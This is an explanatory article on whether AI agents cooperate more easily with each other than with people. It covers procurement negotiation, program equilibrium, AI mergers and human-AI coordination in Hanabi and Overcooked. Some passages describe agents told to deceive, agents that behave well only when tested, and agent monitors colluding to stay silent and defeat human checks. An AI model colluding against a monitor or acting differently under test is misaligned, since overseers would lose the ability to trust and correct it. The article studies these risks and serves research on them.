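# Whether AI agents cooperate more readily with each other than with humans

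## The claim that machines will be easier partners for each other than people are

An AI agent is software that pursues a goal over many steps with little supervision. Today's agents are usually built on language models, which are programs that learn to produce text from large amounts of it. The person or organisation an agent acts for is its principal. Firms already use agents to negotiate purchases. Several writers on AI risk expect agents to cooperate more easily with each other than with people, because two programs can share message formats, act at the same speed and perhaps inspect how the other will decide. If so, agents could come to trade and coordinate mostly among themselves, and people could be left out of deals that shape their lives. This worry is about what the literature calls a multipolar future, in which there are many powerful AI systems or owners and none is dominant.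 Humanity might then lose its influence gradually, without any single machine taking over.

### One order, placed twice

Suppose a supermarket chain needs 400 shopping carts and would like 45 days to pay for them instead of 30. Its AI purchasing agent drafts an offer in seconds and sends it to a sales manager at a cart maker. The manager doesn't read it until Tuesday, asks the finance department whether the firm can carry another 15 days of credit, and replies on Friday with a higher price. The agent sends a counter-offer within seconds.

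Walmart has run deals much like this one, using a chatbot from the software firm Pactum to negotiate with human suppliers of goods and services such as carts and fleet services. ProcureCon, a conference for procurement managers, quotes the *Harvard Business Review* as saying that the pilot chatbot reached agreement with 64% of suppliers and that negotiations took 11 days on average. The fastest automated negotiation in Pactum's *5 reasons why suppliers prefer negotiating with AI* took 87 seconds. A vendor's fastest case isn't directly comparable with an average, but it suggests that the software accounts for very little of the 11 days. Most of that time probably passes while people read, consult colleagues and get round to replying.

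Distrust can also make automated negotiation harder. The sales manager may wonder whether the chain means to buy from him at all. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Procurement in the Age of Automation* reports that suppliers without an existing contract often suspect buyers of using automated rounds merely to push down the incumbent's price, and that the buyers' own staff often reject the tools for fear of being replaced by them. MIT CTL's *How AI Is Reshaping Supplier Negotiations* reports that a human expert approves the final agreement at the shipping company Maersk, whereas Walmart lets a system settle replenishment terms for cheap, frequently purchased goods without human approval.

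If the cart maker also has an agent, with a lowest price and a credit limit that the sales manager set last month, a matching program can check whether the two firms' limits overlap. MIT IDE's *How MIT students taught AI agents to trade* describes a student-built marketplace where the check covers price, quantity, timing, location and quality, and a negotiation room opens in milliseconds if a deal is possible. The two agents swap a few offers and either agree or walk away, without either firm waiting for the other. The firms now need trust before and after the negotiation rather than during it. Each must trust beforehand that it gave its agent the right limits, and afterwards that the carts will arrive and the invoice will be paid.

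Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) shows the same shift with real goods. For a week in December 2025, the AI company let agents trade the belongings of 69 employees, and they struck 186 deals without anyone signing off. One agent asked for about $75 for a ten-year-old folding bike, another offered $55, and they settled on $65. People still gave an interview of under ten minutes at the start and handed over the goods at the end. One employee's agent bought him a snowboard identical to one he already owned. Economists call this kind of loss an agency cost. The principal avoids the work of negotiating but bears the loss when the agent misjudges what the principal wants.

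### The argument in four steps

Finding a partner, explaining, waiting, checking and enforcing all cost something. Economists call the total transaction cost; "dealing cost" is a plainer name for it. The argument runs:

1. Shared protocols, speed and legibility make dealing cheaper between two agents than between an agent and a person. A protocol is a technical standard by which programs find, address, instruct or pay one another. Legibility is how well one party can inspect or predict how another will decide.
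2. Agents therefore prefer each other. "Prefer" implies no feeling here, only that the agent, or the firm that configured it, picks machine partners more often.
3. Competition rewards those who deal this way. They close more deals at lower cost, and rivals who insist on a human at the table lose business or copy them.
4. People become third parties: the deals affect them, and they have no part in making them.

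The idea that AI systems will have unusually low transaction costs is older than language models. Wei Dai's *trade or merge?* (2008) starts with two companies that want to cooperate. They can trade, which brings the costs of bargaining, enforcing contracts and missing opportunities because each knows things the other does not, or they can merge, which avoids some of these costs but raises agency costs. Dai thought merging might suit two AIs far better than it suits companies, since they could create a third AI to act for both. His 2019 post, *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost*, adds that an AI that lets a human shut it down or alter it would seemingly be unable to merge with one that does not, so human control might itself be a competitive disadvantage in finding partners.

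Dai assumes that an AI has explicit goals that someone could combine with another AI's. *Why should we expect AIs to coordinate well*, a 2023 reply, disputes this for systems whose goals lie somewhere inside a neural network, and compares AIs reading each other's source code to humans coordinating by looking at each other's brain scans. Similarity may offer an easier way to coordinate. Developers can copy an agent, branch it and retrain it slightly, and *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI* (2026) raises the possibility that similar agents will more often share goals and coordinate easily. The *Project Deal* agents, all versions of Anthropic's Claude, bargained in ordinary English with no preset negotiation protocol. This suggests that agents don't need special machine formats to cooperate, though it leaves open how much such formats might help.

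Cheaper dealing does not by itself produce a preference for machines. Let *v* be what a partner has to offer and *c* the cost of dealing with that partner. An agent does better with the machine than with the person only if

*v*(machine) − *c*(machine) > *v*(person) − *c*(person).

A person who owns the land, holds the licence or controls the budget may be worth an 11-day wait. People can also hire agents, which gives them most of the reduction in dealing costs but adds some agency cost. They would still be parties to the deal but would no longer negotiate it themselves. People aren't always reluctant to deal with machines, either. Roughly 75% of Walmart's suppliers preferred the chatbot to a human negotiator, according to Fox Business' *Walmart using AI to negotiate cost, purchase terms with vendors*, though for a small supplier the realistic alternative may have been very little negotiation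 at all.

As for competition, early figures show growth in both agent-run and human-run purchasing. *The Two-Sided Agentic Market in Enterprise Procurement*, from the software vendor Keelvar, counts "sourcing events", rounds in which a buyer invites bids. Agents run about 15,000 of these a month, while human-run events have roughly tripled since 2023, to around 1,700. Events in which the supplier also uses an agent first appeared in December 2025. These counts come from one vendor's own business. They are at least as consistent with agents taking on purchases that nobody previously had time to negotiate as with agents replacing people.

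### Critch's warning and the Cooperative AI programme

Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, stated the fear of exclusion early and much more sharply in a 2020 survey of research areas. He scored each area on how much it would help prevent AI from posing risks on the scale of human extinction. He gave 2 out of 10 to multi-agent reinforcement learning, which trains several agents by trial and error in a shared environment. He thought it would most likely help companies deploy fleets of rapidly interacting machines. He rated work on getting separately trained agents to cooperate in competitive settings as the most useful part, since conflicts between fleets could do collateral damage to humanity. But he thought even that work risked helping machines "to cooperate and/or collude at the exclusion of humans", who might gradually lose their say and perhaps be replaced by machines that cooperate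 better and faster. He later developed this idea into the "production web", a scenario of self-sustaining automated industry.

Critch also gave a reason why third parties should fare worse as agents multiply. Two agents whose aims do not quite match complicate each other's surroundings, and coping with that takes up reasoning they might otherwise have devoted to bystanders. Courts also find it easier to punish a harm when one party is responsible than when it arises between several. The argument is based on plausibility, with no measurements to show how large the effect is, and the warning is a remark within a longer assessment.

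In the same year, Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020), mostly at DeepMind and Oxford, proposed a research programme to develop more of what worried Critch. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* defines the field as AI research that helps individuals, "humans and machines", to improve their joint welfare. It groups the necessary abilities under understanding, communication, commitment and institutions. The group want machines to have these abilities with people as well as with each other, but they expect the two kinds of cooperation to differ in difficulty. They say machine-to-machine cooperation may involve higher bandwidth and hard-to-interpret languages, and they call common ground between humans and machines perhaps the greatest challenge in communication. One of their examples comes close to the claim that machines are easier partners for each other. Self-driving cars that performed well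 among other autonomous vehicles struggled with assertive human drivers, even those who only inched forward at a junction.

Dafoe and colleagues acknowledge that cooperation, which by definition helps those who cooperate, may hurt outsiders, as when bidders in an auction collude against the seller. They still hypothesize that "large and broadly distributed" gains in cooperative ability tend to make the world better off. Their reasons are that the benefit to cooperators is direct while the harm to outsiders is a side effect, that gains in the power to coerce largely cancel out when everyone has them, and that larger and more inclusive groups have tended to do better in history. The hypothesis does not cover the case Critch fears, because if machines get much better at cooperating with each other and people do not get better at cooperating with machines, the gains are not broadly distributed.

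### The prisoner's dilemma

Much of the evidence on cooperation comes from a small game. In it, the chain and the cart maker trade once, and neither can appeal to a court. The chain, as buyer, cooperates by paying in full, and the cart maker cooperates by shipping sound carts. Either one defects by cheating. Each cell lists the buyer's payoff first.

| | Seller cooperates | Seller defects |
|---|---|---|
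| **Buyer cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Buyer defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the seller cooperates, the buyer gets 5 by cheating and 3 by paying. If the seller cheats, the buyer gets 1 by cheating and 0 by paying. So cheating is better for the buyer whatever the seller does, and the same is true for the seller. Two sensible players therefore end up with 1 each when they could have had 3 each. Promising to cooperate doesn't help, because each would gain by breaking the promise.

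Repeating the game can make cooperation worthwhile. Suppose each round is followed by another with probability *p*, and each player cheats forever once the other has cheated. Steady cooperation yields 3 per round, for an average total of 3/(1 − *p*). Cheating now yields 5 at once and 1 in each later round, for an average total of 5 + *p*/(1 − *p*). Cooperating is therefore at least as good as cheating when *p* is at least one half.

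Dafoe and colleagues stress another solution, conditional commitment, in which one player binds itself to cooperate if and only if the other does. The other player then chooses between a payoff of 3 for cooperating and 1 for defecting. A program might make such a commitment credible by letting its partner read its code. People mostly rely on contracts, deposits and reputation, which take time and money, so readable code could give machines an advantage.

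The table shows payoffs only for the two players. If they are cart makers and "cooperating" means keeping prices high, the supermarket that buys their carts pays for the 3 that each of them receives.

### Three ways of being left out

"Excluded" can mean at least three losses, and they need not come together.

A person is excluded from dealing when she no longer transacts herself. Someone who saves in an index fund, for example, never picks a share or haggles over its price, but she still gets the proceeds and can sell the fund tomorrow if she dislikes it.

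People excluded from decisions lose control over those who make the deals. For example, the beneficiary of a family trust may receive a cheque every quarter but have no power to instruct or dismiss the trustees.

Exclusion from the proceeds means no longer receiving the gains. For example, a café owner may run her own shop and bargain with her suppliers, but her landlord may raise the rent whenever her takings go up.

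If the four-step argument holds, it shows only that people would be excluded from dealing. The employees in *Project Deal* did no dealing for a week, but they had set the terms, and they kept the bikes and the money. To show that humanity would be disempowered, meaning that it would lose influence over its own future in a lasting way, the argument would also need to show that principals lose the ability to instruct or replace their agents, or that the gains stop reaching most people.

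### What would test the claim

The claim compares two kinds of partner, so evidence from agents dealing only with each other cannot settle it. A test would have to pair the same agent once with a machine and once with a human, on the same task and for the same stakes, keeping everything else equal, including the information, the message channel and the time allowed for an answer. The experimenter would record how often each pair agrees, how long it takes, how much the two gain together and how they split it. Since speed is one of the claimed advantages, the comparison should be run both with the partners answering at the same pace and with each answering at its own. If the gap disappears when the agent has to wait equally long for both, speed explains the gap, and people could close much of it by sending agents of their own.

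People often cooperate less with a partner they know to be artificial, a pattern that *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (2026) reviews as the "machine penalty". A mixed pair may therefore do badly because the person holds back, even if the agent treats humans and machines alike. A fair test would vary whether the partner is a human or a machine and, independently, what each side believes its partner is.

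Existing experiments only partly test this claim. *Playing Against the Machine* (2026) uses a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which people play with either an AI or a human under the same communication rules, so it measures how humans, not AI agents, respond to each kind of partner. In *Cooperate to Compete* (2026), humans and language-model agents played the same game of conquest and negotiation. Humans closed 83.5% of their negotiations, compared with 94.0% for the standard agents and 96.0% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, but humans also won more often than the standard agents. They made more counter-offers and were more willing to walk away, whereas the agents tended to accept the offers they received. A high rate of agreement may just mean that a player bargains softly, so a test of the claim has to measure what players gain as well as how often they reach a deal.

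Apart from speed, there may also be little difference between how well agents cooperate with each other and how well they cooperate with people. *CooperBench* (2026) reports that the coding agents of the time did much worse working together than a single agent given the same total workload. *CooperBench* also theorises that cooperation with humans and cooperation with other agents draw on the same underlying abilities. If so, an agent that learns to work well with machines will have learned most of what it needs to work well with people.

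## Legibility: programs that read each other's source code

A promise to cooperate is worthless in the one-off trade between the supermarket chain and the cart maker, but a program that the other side can read could bind the firm that submits it. *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) builds on John von Neumann's observation in the 1940s that a program is both a set of instructions to run and a file that another program can read. Suppose each firm submits a program to choose between cooperating and cheating on its behalf, and each program receives the full text of the other before it chooses. The two programs form a program equilibrium if neither firm could earn more by submitting a different one while the other firm's program stays the same.

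*Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) cites versions of the idea from as early as 1984, before Tennenholtz named it and proved a general result about it.

### Cooperating with an exact copy

Tennenholtz's program for the prisoner's dilemma is one line long. If the other program's text is identical to mine, cooperate; otherwise, cheat.

If both firms hand in this program, the texts match, both programs cooperate and each firm earns 3. If the cart maker hands in anything else, the texts differ, the chain's program cheats, and the cart maker earns at most 1. The same holds for the chain, so neither firm has a reason to switch. Cooperation is stable even though the firms play only once, with no court to enforce it and no future business at stake.

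The same trick works in many other games. Tennenholtz proved that any achievable outcome is stable for some set of programs if it gives each player at least as much as that player could earn with all the others trying to keep its payoff low. The programs compare texts, and if one player's text differs, the others switch to whatever hurts that player most.

Comparing texts is fragile, though. In Filan's interview *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (2026), Oesterheld, a Carnegie Mellon University researcher who has written much of the recent work on the subject, gives examples of how little it takes to break the scheme. If one programmer leaves an extra space, or states the same rule in a different order ("if the programs differ, cheat; otherwise cooperate"), both programs cheat. Two firms that talk beforehand can agree on a text, but two that write their software separately will almost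 never produce the same file.

### Cooperating on proof

A sturdier program responds to what the other program does, however its code is written. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Bárász, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) describes a program that searches for a mathematical proof that the other will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and cheats if it doesn't. As long as the proof system proves only true statements, nobody can exploit such a program, because it never cooperates with a program that will cheat.

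When two of these programs meet, they cooperate, even though each does so only if it can prove that the other will. One might expect each to wait on the other forever, or to give up and cheat. They cooperate because of a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. In the simplest case, a program faces its own copy. Let *P* be the statement "this program cooperates with its copy".

1. Anyone who reads the code can see that if a proof of *P* exists, the search will find it and the program will cooperate. So the proof system can establish the sentence "if *P* has a proof, then *P* is true".
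2. Löb's theorem says that whenever a proof system can establish that sentence about a statement, it can also prove the statement itself.
3. So *P* has a proof. Both copies find it, and both cooperate.

The second step is strange because Löb showed that a proof system can prove "if this statement is provable, then it is true" only for statements it can already prove, although it seems that a decent system should be able to do so for any statement.

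A real program can't search forever, which complicates the argument. If the program stops after checking all proofs of up to *k* characters, it could miss a longer proof of *P*. Critch's *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) gives a version of the theorem for proofs of limited length, which implies that the copies cooperate once *k* is large enough. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues have since checked the result by computer in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026).

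Their work also indicates how hard such proofs are. The players are toy programs of a few lines each, but the machine-checked analysis of their behavior runs to about 159,000 lines, most of which language models wrote. Some pairings are still unsettled. Sometimes one program cooperates only because its own proof search failed, and the other would have to prove that it failed. Whether that proof fits within the search limit depends on an open problem in logic.

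### Cooperating after a trial run

*Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) proposes a program that needs no formal logic. With a small probability *e*, it cooperates immediately. Otherwise, it runs the other program with itself as the opponent and copies the result.

The *e* makes the process stop. Without it, the first program would run the second, which would run the first, and so on without end. With *e* = 0.1, each program in the chain has a one-in-ten chance of cooperating without running the other, so the chain contains nine simulations on average. The last program in the chain cooperates, the one that ran it copies that move, and so on back to the first. Two copies therefore always cooperate and earn 3 each.

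Now suppose the cart maker hands in a program that always cheats. The chain's program cooperates outright a tenth of the time, and the cart maker gets 5. The rest of the time it runs the cart maker's program, sees it cheat and cheats too, which leaves the cart maker with 1:

0.1 × 5 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.4.

That is less than half of what cooperating would have earned. Cheating at random half the time earns about 2.4, still less than 3. With these payoffs, full cooperation remains the best reply as long as *e* is at most one third. The chain also loses a little by being generous, since it earns 0.9 against a constant cheater, while a program that always cheated would earn 1. Oesterheld compares his program to tit for tat, the strategy for repeated games that starts by cooperating and then copies the other player's last move. Here the programs simulate the earlier rounds, and the firms trade only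 once.

With more than two players, this method can start an unlimited number of simulations. If each of three programs runs both of the others with probability 0.9, every simulation starts 1.8 new ones on average. Cooper and colleagues solve this by giving all the programs the same sequence of random numbers, which fixes in advance how deep the simulations go. The programs can then achieve nearly everything that Tennenholtz's text-matching programs can. Cooper and colleagues also prove that programs that rely on simulation can't reach all of those outcomes without the shared sequence. So groups of more than two agents would need some common infrastructure, in addition to readable code, to get the full benefit of reading each other.

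Programs of different designs can also cooperate. Oesterheld (2022) shows in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* that if one player submits the trial-run program and the other a proof-based one, the result is also a cooperative equilibrium. Two firms could therefore, in principle, cooperate through software they wrote without consulting each other.

### When one of the players is a person

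If the sales manager himself took the cart maker's place, the first program would find no text matching its own and would cheat. The proof-based program would have no code to reason about, so it would find no proof and cheat as well. The trial-run program would have nothing to run. Oesterheld points out to Filan that he may have a vague model of how another person's brain works, but he can't execute it. Unless its designer wrote in some other fallback, that program would have only its one-in-ten chance of cooperating with the manager.

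This is about the clearest theoretical support for the first step of the four-step argument. The same code that cooperates with a stranger's software defects against even an honest human. But it does so because its designer chose that default, and the designer could instead rely on the methods people already use with each other.

Repeated dealings can sustain cooperation without anyone reading anyone's mind. Reputation extends this to partners who will never meet again, provided that others hear about the cheating. A deposit works even for a single trade. If each side puts up 2 and forfeits it by cheating, cheating an honest partner yields 5 − 2 = 3, which is no better than cooperating. A contract does the same through the courts, but if a court punishes only half of all breaches, the penalty has to be 4. All of these take work, since someone must hold the deposit, judge whether the carts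 were sound, or spread the news.

Changing the order of moves can help too. Suppose the cart maker is now the one with the software, and its published program ships the carts if and only if the payment has arrived. This conditional commitment works with a human buyer because the program runs after she has acted, so it doesn't need to predict her. Only one side needs to be legible, as long as the buyer has good reason to believe that the published program controls the warehouse.

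The person can instead send a program, as in Tennenholtz's original setup. His players are people, and the programs act for them, like the eBay bidding agents that raise a user's bid up to a limit. Read this way, program equilibrium is a theory of how people could cooperate better by acting through software. Trial markets in which agents trade for human owners already work roughly like this. The person keeps the proceeds and can submit a different program next time. Organisations already have something similar in company bylaws and constitutions, which Duclaux and colleagues count among the devices by which players can make their commitments readable to each other.

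### Merging into a joint successor

Two AIs might do more than read each other's code. In the merger that Dai describes, the joint successor's goal is a weighted average of their own goals, and they transfer all their information and physical assets to it. If the first AI values an outcome at *A* and the second values it at *B*, the successor pursues

*w* × *A* + (1 − *w*) × *B*,

where *w* is the weight they agreed on. Afterwards there is nobody left to cheat. Each of them has to check only that the successor will pursue the agreed goal, and each can do so while they are building it. Dai thinks this much easier than proving what code an existing AI is running. If he is right, a whole society of AIs might merge voluntarily into one. For minds that can't merge but can alter themselves, he suggests that all of them adopt a common goal under the eye of a trusted third party, though he adds that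 this may stall when only two blocs remain and no one is left to play the third party.

His later post, *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost*, responds to the economist Robin Hanson. Hanson had argued that humans could live comfortably among far more capable robots, much as retirees do in a foreign country, if the robots kept the peace among themselves with the same laws that protected human property. Dai replies that AIs able to merge would have no reason to use laws among themselves. People who live off their property would then depend on laws that the most powerful parties no longer needed, and could lose their income as well as being excluded from deals.

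The suggestion rests on some large assumptions. The two AIs must still bargain over *w*, and each gains by exaggerating how well it would do alone. They also need a way to identify the successor's goal, and the earlier objection about goals hidden inside a neural network applies here too. Even if they watched its training together, they would not know what it had learned to pursue.

### Neural networks are not readable code

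An AI agent's behavior depends mostly on the billions of numbers inside its language model, which are hard to interpret even with a copy of them. Cooper and colleagues say that proving anything about the output of a large neural network may be difficult or impossible. They prefer simulation partly because one can run a network without understanding it. But a simulation requires a copy of the model, its owner's instructions and whatever data it will see, and a firm has good commercial reasons to keep all of these private. Machines can also become good partners without reading each other's code, since game-playing agents can learn to coordinate through practice.

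One possible way around this is for a language model to write a short program that plays for it. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) adds the idea of using language models as approximate interpreters, which read another agent's program and estimate what it will do without running it or proving anything about it.

In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) gave models the code for 239 repeated prisoner's dilemma strategies from a public library. The models had to predict, from the code alone, whether each strategy would cooperate for ten rounds against a partner that always cooperates. Random guessing would score 50%. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, got 88.0% right when the researchers removed comments and revealing names, and 84.2% when they replaced every name in the code with gibberish. So the models weren't just recognising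 famous strategies by their labels. They did worse on strategies that involve chance.

Then the researchers had copies of one model, Kimi K2, write programs to play each other. A match had ten stages. At each stage both agents wrote a program, and the two programs received each other's code and played ten rounds. The agents saw the results and the opponent's last program before writing the next one. The researchers told some agents only to maximise their score, some to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and some to deceive where it helped. The payoffs were again 5, 3, 1 and 0. The researchers also used a second game, in which players move around a grid collecting coins, and a player loses 2 points when the opponent takes a coin of that player's colour.

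All three kinds of agent generally scored best with a cooperative partner. The other two kinds exploited the cooperative agents, but only moderately. A simulation then let the better-scoring kinds spread through a population. In the prisoner's dilemma, the population could settle on either the cooperative kind or the deceptive kind, depending on the starting mix. In the coin game, the plain score-maximisers took over, so readable code was not enough on its own to make cooperation prevail.

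In the first stage, the agents' programs often inspected the opponent's code. After that they did so much less and responded mainly to how the opponent had behaved, while the agents adjusted their strategy between stages. In the prisoner's dilemma, the agents drifted towards simple variants of tit for tat. This makes sense, because a player in a repeated game can learn a partner's habits by watching. The shift also weakens the case for a special machine advantage, since an agent can watch a human partner just as well. Program equilibrium matters most for one-off deals, but the experiment included no one-off deals and no human players. The 88% also came from a 2024 or 2025 model and may well understate what current models can do.

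### The code shown may not be the code run

Tennenholtz assumes that a shared computer receives both programs and runs them as submitted. Firms ordinarily run their own software on their own servers, so one could publish an honest program and run a different one.

Duclaux and colleagues prove that if each player can always replace its program with one that looks the same to the partner but acts differently, the stable outcomes are exactly those of the original game, leaving aside programs chosen at random. In the prisoner's dilemma, both sides cheat, as if there had been no code to read. Testing the other side's agent doesn't remove the problem, because an agent that can tell a test from a real deal may behave well only in the test.

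Partial transparency can still be enough for cooperation if what the partner sees is related to what the program does. The same researchers simulated populations drawn from eight small programs, none of them a language model. Each program received a rough signal of which of the eight it was facing, and cooperated if it was sufficiently confident that the partner was one it should cooperate with. The researchers measured transparency as the share of uncertainty that the signal removed. When programs had to be 80% confident and the signal reflected how the partner behaves, every equilibrium at a transparency of 0.47 was mutual cheating. At 0.48 a fully cooperative equilibrium appeared, and every simulated population reached it. The required transparency was only 0.14 when programs had to be 50% confident, but it was complete transparency when they had to be certain.

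We can't infer from eight hand-picked programs where such a threshold would lie for real agents, and its sharpness depends partly on an assumption about the open problem in logic mentioned earlier. But if the general pattern holds, and cooperation needs only a fairly good idea of what the partner will do, then humans with a track record and firms with published rules are not so far behind a program that anyone can read.

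### Reading also helps threats and collusion

Tennenholtz's general theorem shows that many outcomes besides the fair one can be stable. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player can guarantee itself 1, so any achievable outcome that gives both at least 1 can be an equilibrium. Suppose the cart maker publishes a program that ships sound carts only 40% of the time, and ships none unless the chain submits a program that always pays. The chain then earns 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 by submitting that program, and at most 1 by refusing. The cart maker earns 0.4 × 3 + 0.6 × 5 = 4.2. The theorem gives no reason to expect 3 each instead. Readable code makes threats as credible as promises. A firm that publishes its agent's code may also reveal the lowest price the agent will accept.

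Cooperation between agents can also harm third parties. Duclaux and colleagues are most concerned about cases where developers use AI agents to check each other's work and report misbehaviour. If each agent has an incentive to report the other but both do better when both stay silent, they are in a prisoner's dilemma, and their cooperation defeats the check. The people in charge would then want the agents to know less about each other. They may be able to achieve this by, for instance, hiding from each agent which model it is checking, while keeping the code open to human auditors.

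## Learned conventions: game-playing agents with machine partners and human partners

Game-playing agents that learn to coordinate through practice usually train with copies of themselves, a method called self-play. Several research groups have then paired the trained agents with people in the same game. These experiments come fairly close to testing whether AI agents cooperate more readily with each other than with humans, because the same agent does the same task with both kinds of partner.

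### How practice with a copy produces private habits

Self-play has produced superhuman programs for chess, Go and poker. In those games one player's gain is the other's loss, so an opponent's mistake can only help the program. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) contrasts these games with ones in which both players receive the same score. In the paper's competitive example, the program picks the branch that guarantees it at least 3 points, and it gets 7 if the human replies badly. In the cooperative example, it picks the branch where a good reply gives both players 8 points. If the human makes the other move, both get 1, the worst result available.

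Agents can fail to cooperate even when neither makes a mistake, because there are often several equally good ways to cooperate. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a game in which two players each pull one of ten levers without communicating. They score only if they pull the same lever. Nine of the levers are worth 1 point and the tenth is worth 0.9. In self-play, two copies of an agent train together and settle on one of the nine 1-point levers at random. A pair trained separately will probably settle on a different one. When agents from the two pairs play together, they match about one time in nine, for an expected score of 0.11. They would have done much better if both had pulled the 0.9-point lever, but agents trained by self-play never learn to choose it.

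To address this, Hu and colleagues proposed Other-Play, which still trains an agent with a copy of itself but randomly relabels the game for each player, so that one player's third lever may be the other's seventh. Self-play looks for the pair of strategies with the highest score *J*(*π*₁, *π*₂), while Other-Play looks for the pair with the highest average of *J*(*π*₁, *φ*(*π*₂)) over all relabellings *φ* that leave the game unchanged. Agents can then no longer score well by relying on arbitrary labels, but they can still coordinate on the odd lever because it stands out under any labelling.

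### Hanabi

In the card game Hanabi, players see everyone's cards but their own. They work together to lay out five colours in order from 1 to 5, for a maximum of 25 points, and three wrong cards end the game. They can tell each other about colours and ranks only through a limited supply of hints, so good players use a hint to convey more than its literal meaning.

Hu and colleagues trained twelve agents with the same self-play method, varying only the network design and the random starting point. The agents averaged 23.97 points with their own training partners but only 2.52 with each other. One agent used a colour hint to mean "discard your first card", but its new partner took it to mean "play your second card". *The Hanabi Challenge* (2019) had already reported that separately trained agents scored barely above zero together. All of these partners were machines, so being software was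 not enough to make two agents good partners.

Hu and colleagues then recruited 20 members of a board game club who knew Hanabi but were not experts. Each played one game with an Other-Play agent and one with a leading self-play agent, without being told anything about either. This self-play agent was more robust than the twelve described above.

| Partner | Self-play agent | Other-Play agent |
|---|---|---|
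| Its own copy | 23.99 | about 24 |
| A separately trained agent of the same kind | 20.99 | about 22 |
| A person from the club | 9.15 | 15.75 |

People lost all three lives in 85% of their games with the self-play agent and in 45% of those with the Other-Play agent. The Other-Play agent did better on 15 of the 20 decks and tied on two. It had never trained with people or on human game data.

The change in training roughly halved the gap between the agent's score with a copy of itself and its score with a person, from 15 points to 8. Some of the remaining gap is probably due to skill, since people are weaker at Hanabi. According to *Reinforcement Learning on Human Decision Models for Uniquely Collaborative AI Teammates* (2021), pairs of humans on one Hanabi website average 17, which is not much more than the club members scored with the Other-Play agent. That average may be unreliable because,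 according to *The Hanabi Challenge*, online players often abandon a game once a perfect score is out of reach.

Given a choice of partner, people might reject a learned agent even if it scores well. The 2021 work on human decision models also reports that people still regarded rule-based agents, whose designers write human conventions into them, as better teammates than learned ones, although the rule-based agents had fallen slightly behind in performance. More recent studies therefore measure people's opinions directly. *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (2025) looks for features of an agent's play that predict whether people will like it. *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (2026) had 94 people play Hanabi with a human, a rule-based agent and a learned agent to develop a questionnaire on how cooperative a partner seems.

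### Overcooked

Carroll and colleagues built a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked*, in which two cooks share a kitchen. The cooks put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup, fetch a dish and serve. Each soup earns both of them 20 points. The game has five kitchens. Some are so cramped that the cooks keep getting in each other's way, and in others they have to divide the work.

The researchers recorded about 16 games between humans in each kitchen, split the recordings into two halves, and trained a network on each half to imitate human play. One imitator became a practice partner for a new agent, and the other simulated a human in testing. Agents trained by self-play did very well with copies of themselves, but with the simulated human they struggled to match an agent that only imitated people. The agent that had practised with the first imitator did much better with the simulated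 human.

Carroll and colleagues also trained an agent directly with the simulated human used in the test, to see how high a score was possible with that partner. Even this agent scored substantially less than two self-play agents did together. That loss comes from the simulated human's slower and clumsier play, so no training of the agent can recover it. The self-play agent scored substantially lower still with the simulated human because of its habits, which training can change. Comparing only the self-play agent's scores with each partner would combine the two losses.

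Sixty real people then played in all five kitchens, each with one kind of agent. The agent trained with a human model beat the self-play agents in three kitchens and roughly matched the better of them in the other two. In some cases it did better with a person than two people did together. The advantage was smaller than in simulation, probably because real people worked out the self-play agents' habits and adapted to them, which the simulated human couldn't do.

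In one kitchen, the self-play agents had learned to use only the top pot, so an agent would wait for its human partner to serve the soup from that pot while the human was filling the other one. In a ring-shaped kitchen, the agents went round in only one direction and kept bumping into people until the people gave way. The agent trained with a human model could both lead and follow.

The result depends somewhat on the researchers' decision to exclude 41 games in which people mostly watched the agent or got in its way, apparently to see what would break it. With those games included, the advantage over standard self-play was not quite statistically significant (*p* = 0.06). Carroll and colleagues also considered whether the human model helped only because its erratic play exposed the agent to more situations. They thought this unlikely, but suggested that training on a much wider range of situations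 might recover most of the loss.

### More varied practice partners

Later researchers pursued that suggestion, partly because games with humans are expensive to collect. One method, Fictitious Co-Play, trains many self-play agents and saves copies of each at several stages. *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* (2024) explains that the final agent practises with all of them, so it plays with beginners as well as experts. Another method, CoMeDi, deliberately produces agents whose conventions clash. Such agents could learn merely to sabotage any partner they don't recognise, so the method includes a safeguard against that. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) tested CoMeDi with 25 people in the ring-shaped kitchen. On average, people scored higher with the CoMeDi agent than the 3.25 that people averaged with an expert human partner, though the difference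 was only just significant (*p* = 0.045).

Practicing with a varied group of machines may still not prepare an agent for what people want. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) gives the example of a kitchen where cooks can make onion or tomato soup, and tomato soup takes many extra moves. Every agent trained for points makes onion soup. If a person who dislikes onions reaches for the tomatoes, the agent spoils the soup because none of its practice partners did that. The difficulty is that the person wants something the designers' scoring rule doesn't reward, not that she is unskilled or following an unfamiliar convention. This may be the hardest part of the problem in commerce, since a human customer can want things that no other firm's purchasing agent would ask for.

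Researchers now vary the task as well as the partner. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) trained agents with many partners in many kitchens. In tests, 73 people each played with agents trained by six methods, and the method that varied both partner and kitchen did better than the earlier ones, including Fictitious Co-Play and CoMeDi. This supports Carroll and colleagues' guess that an agent that has to work in any kitchen will learn more general ways of cooperating.

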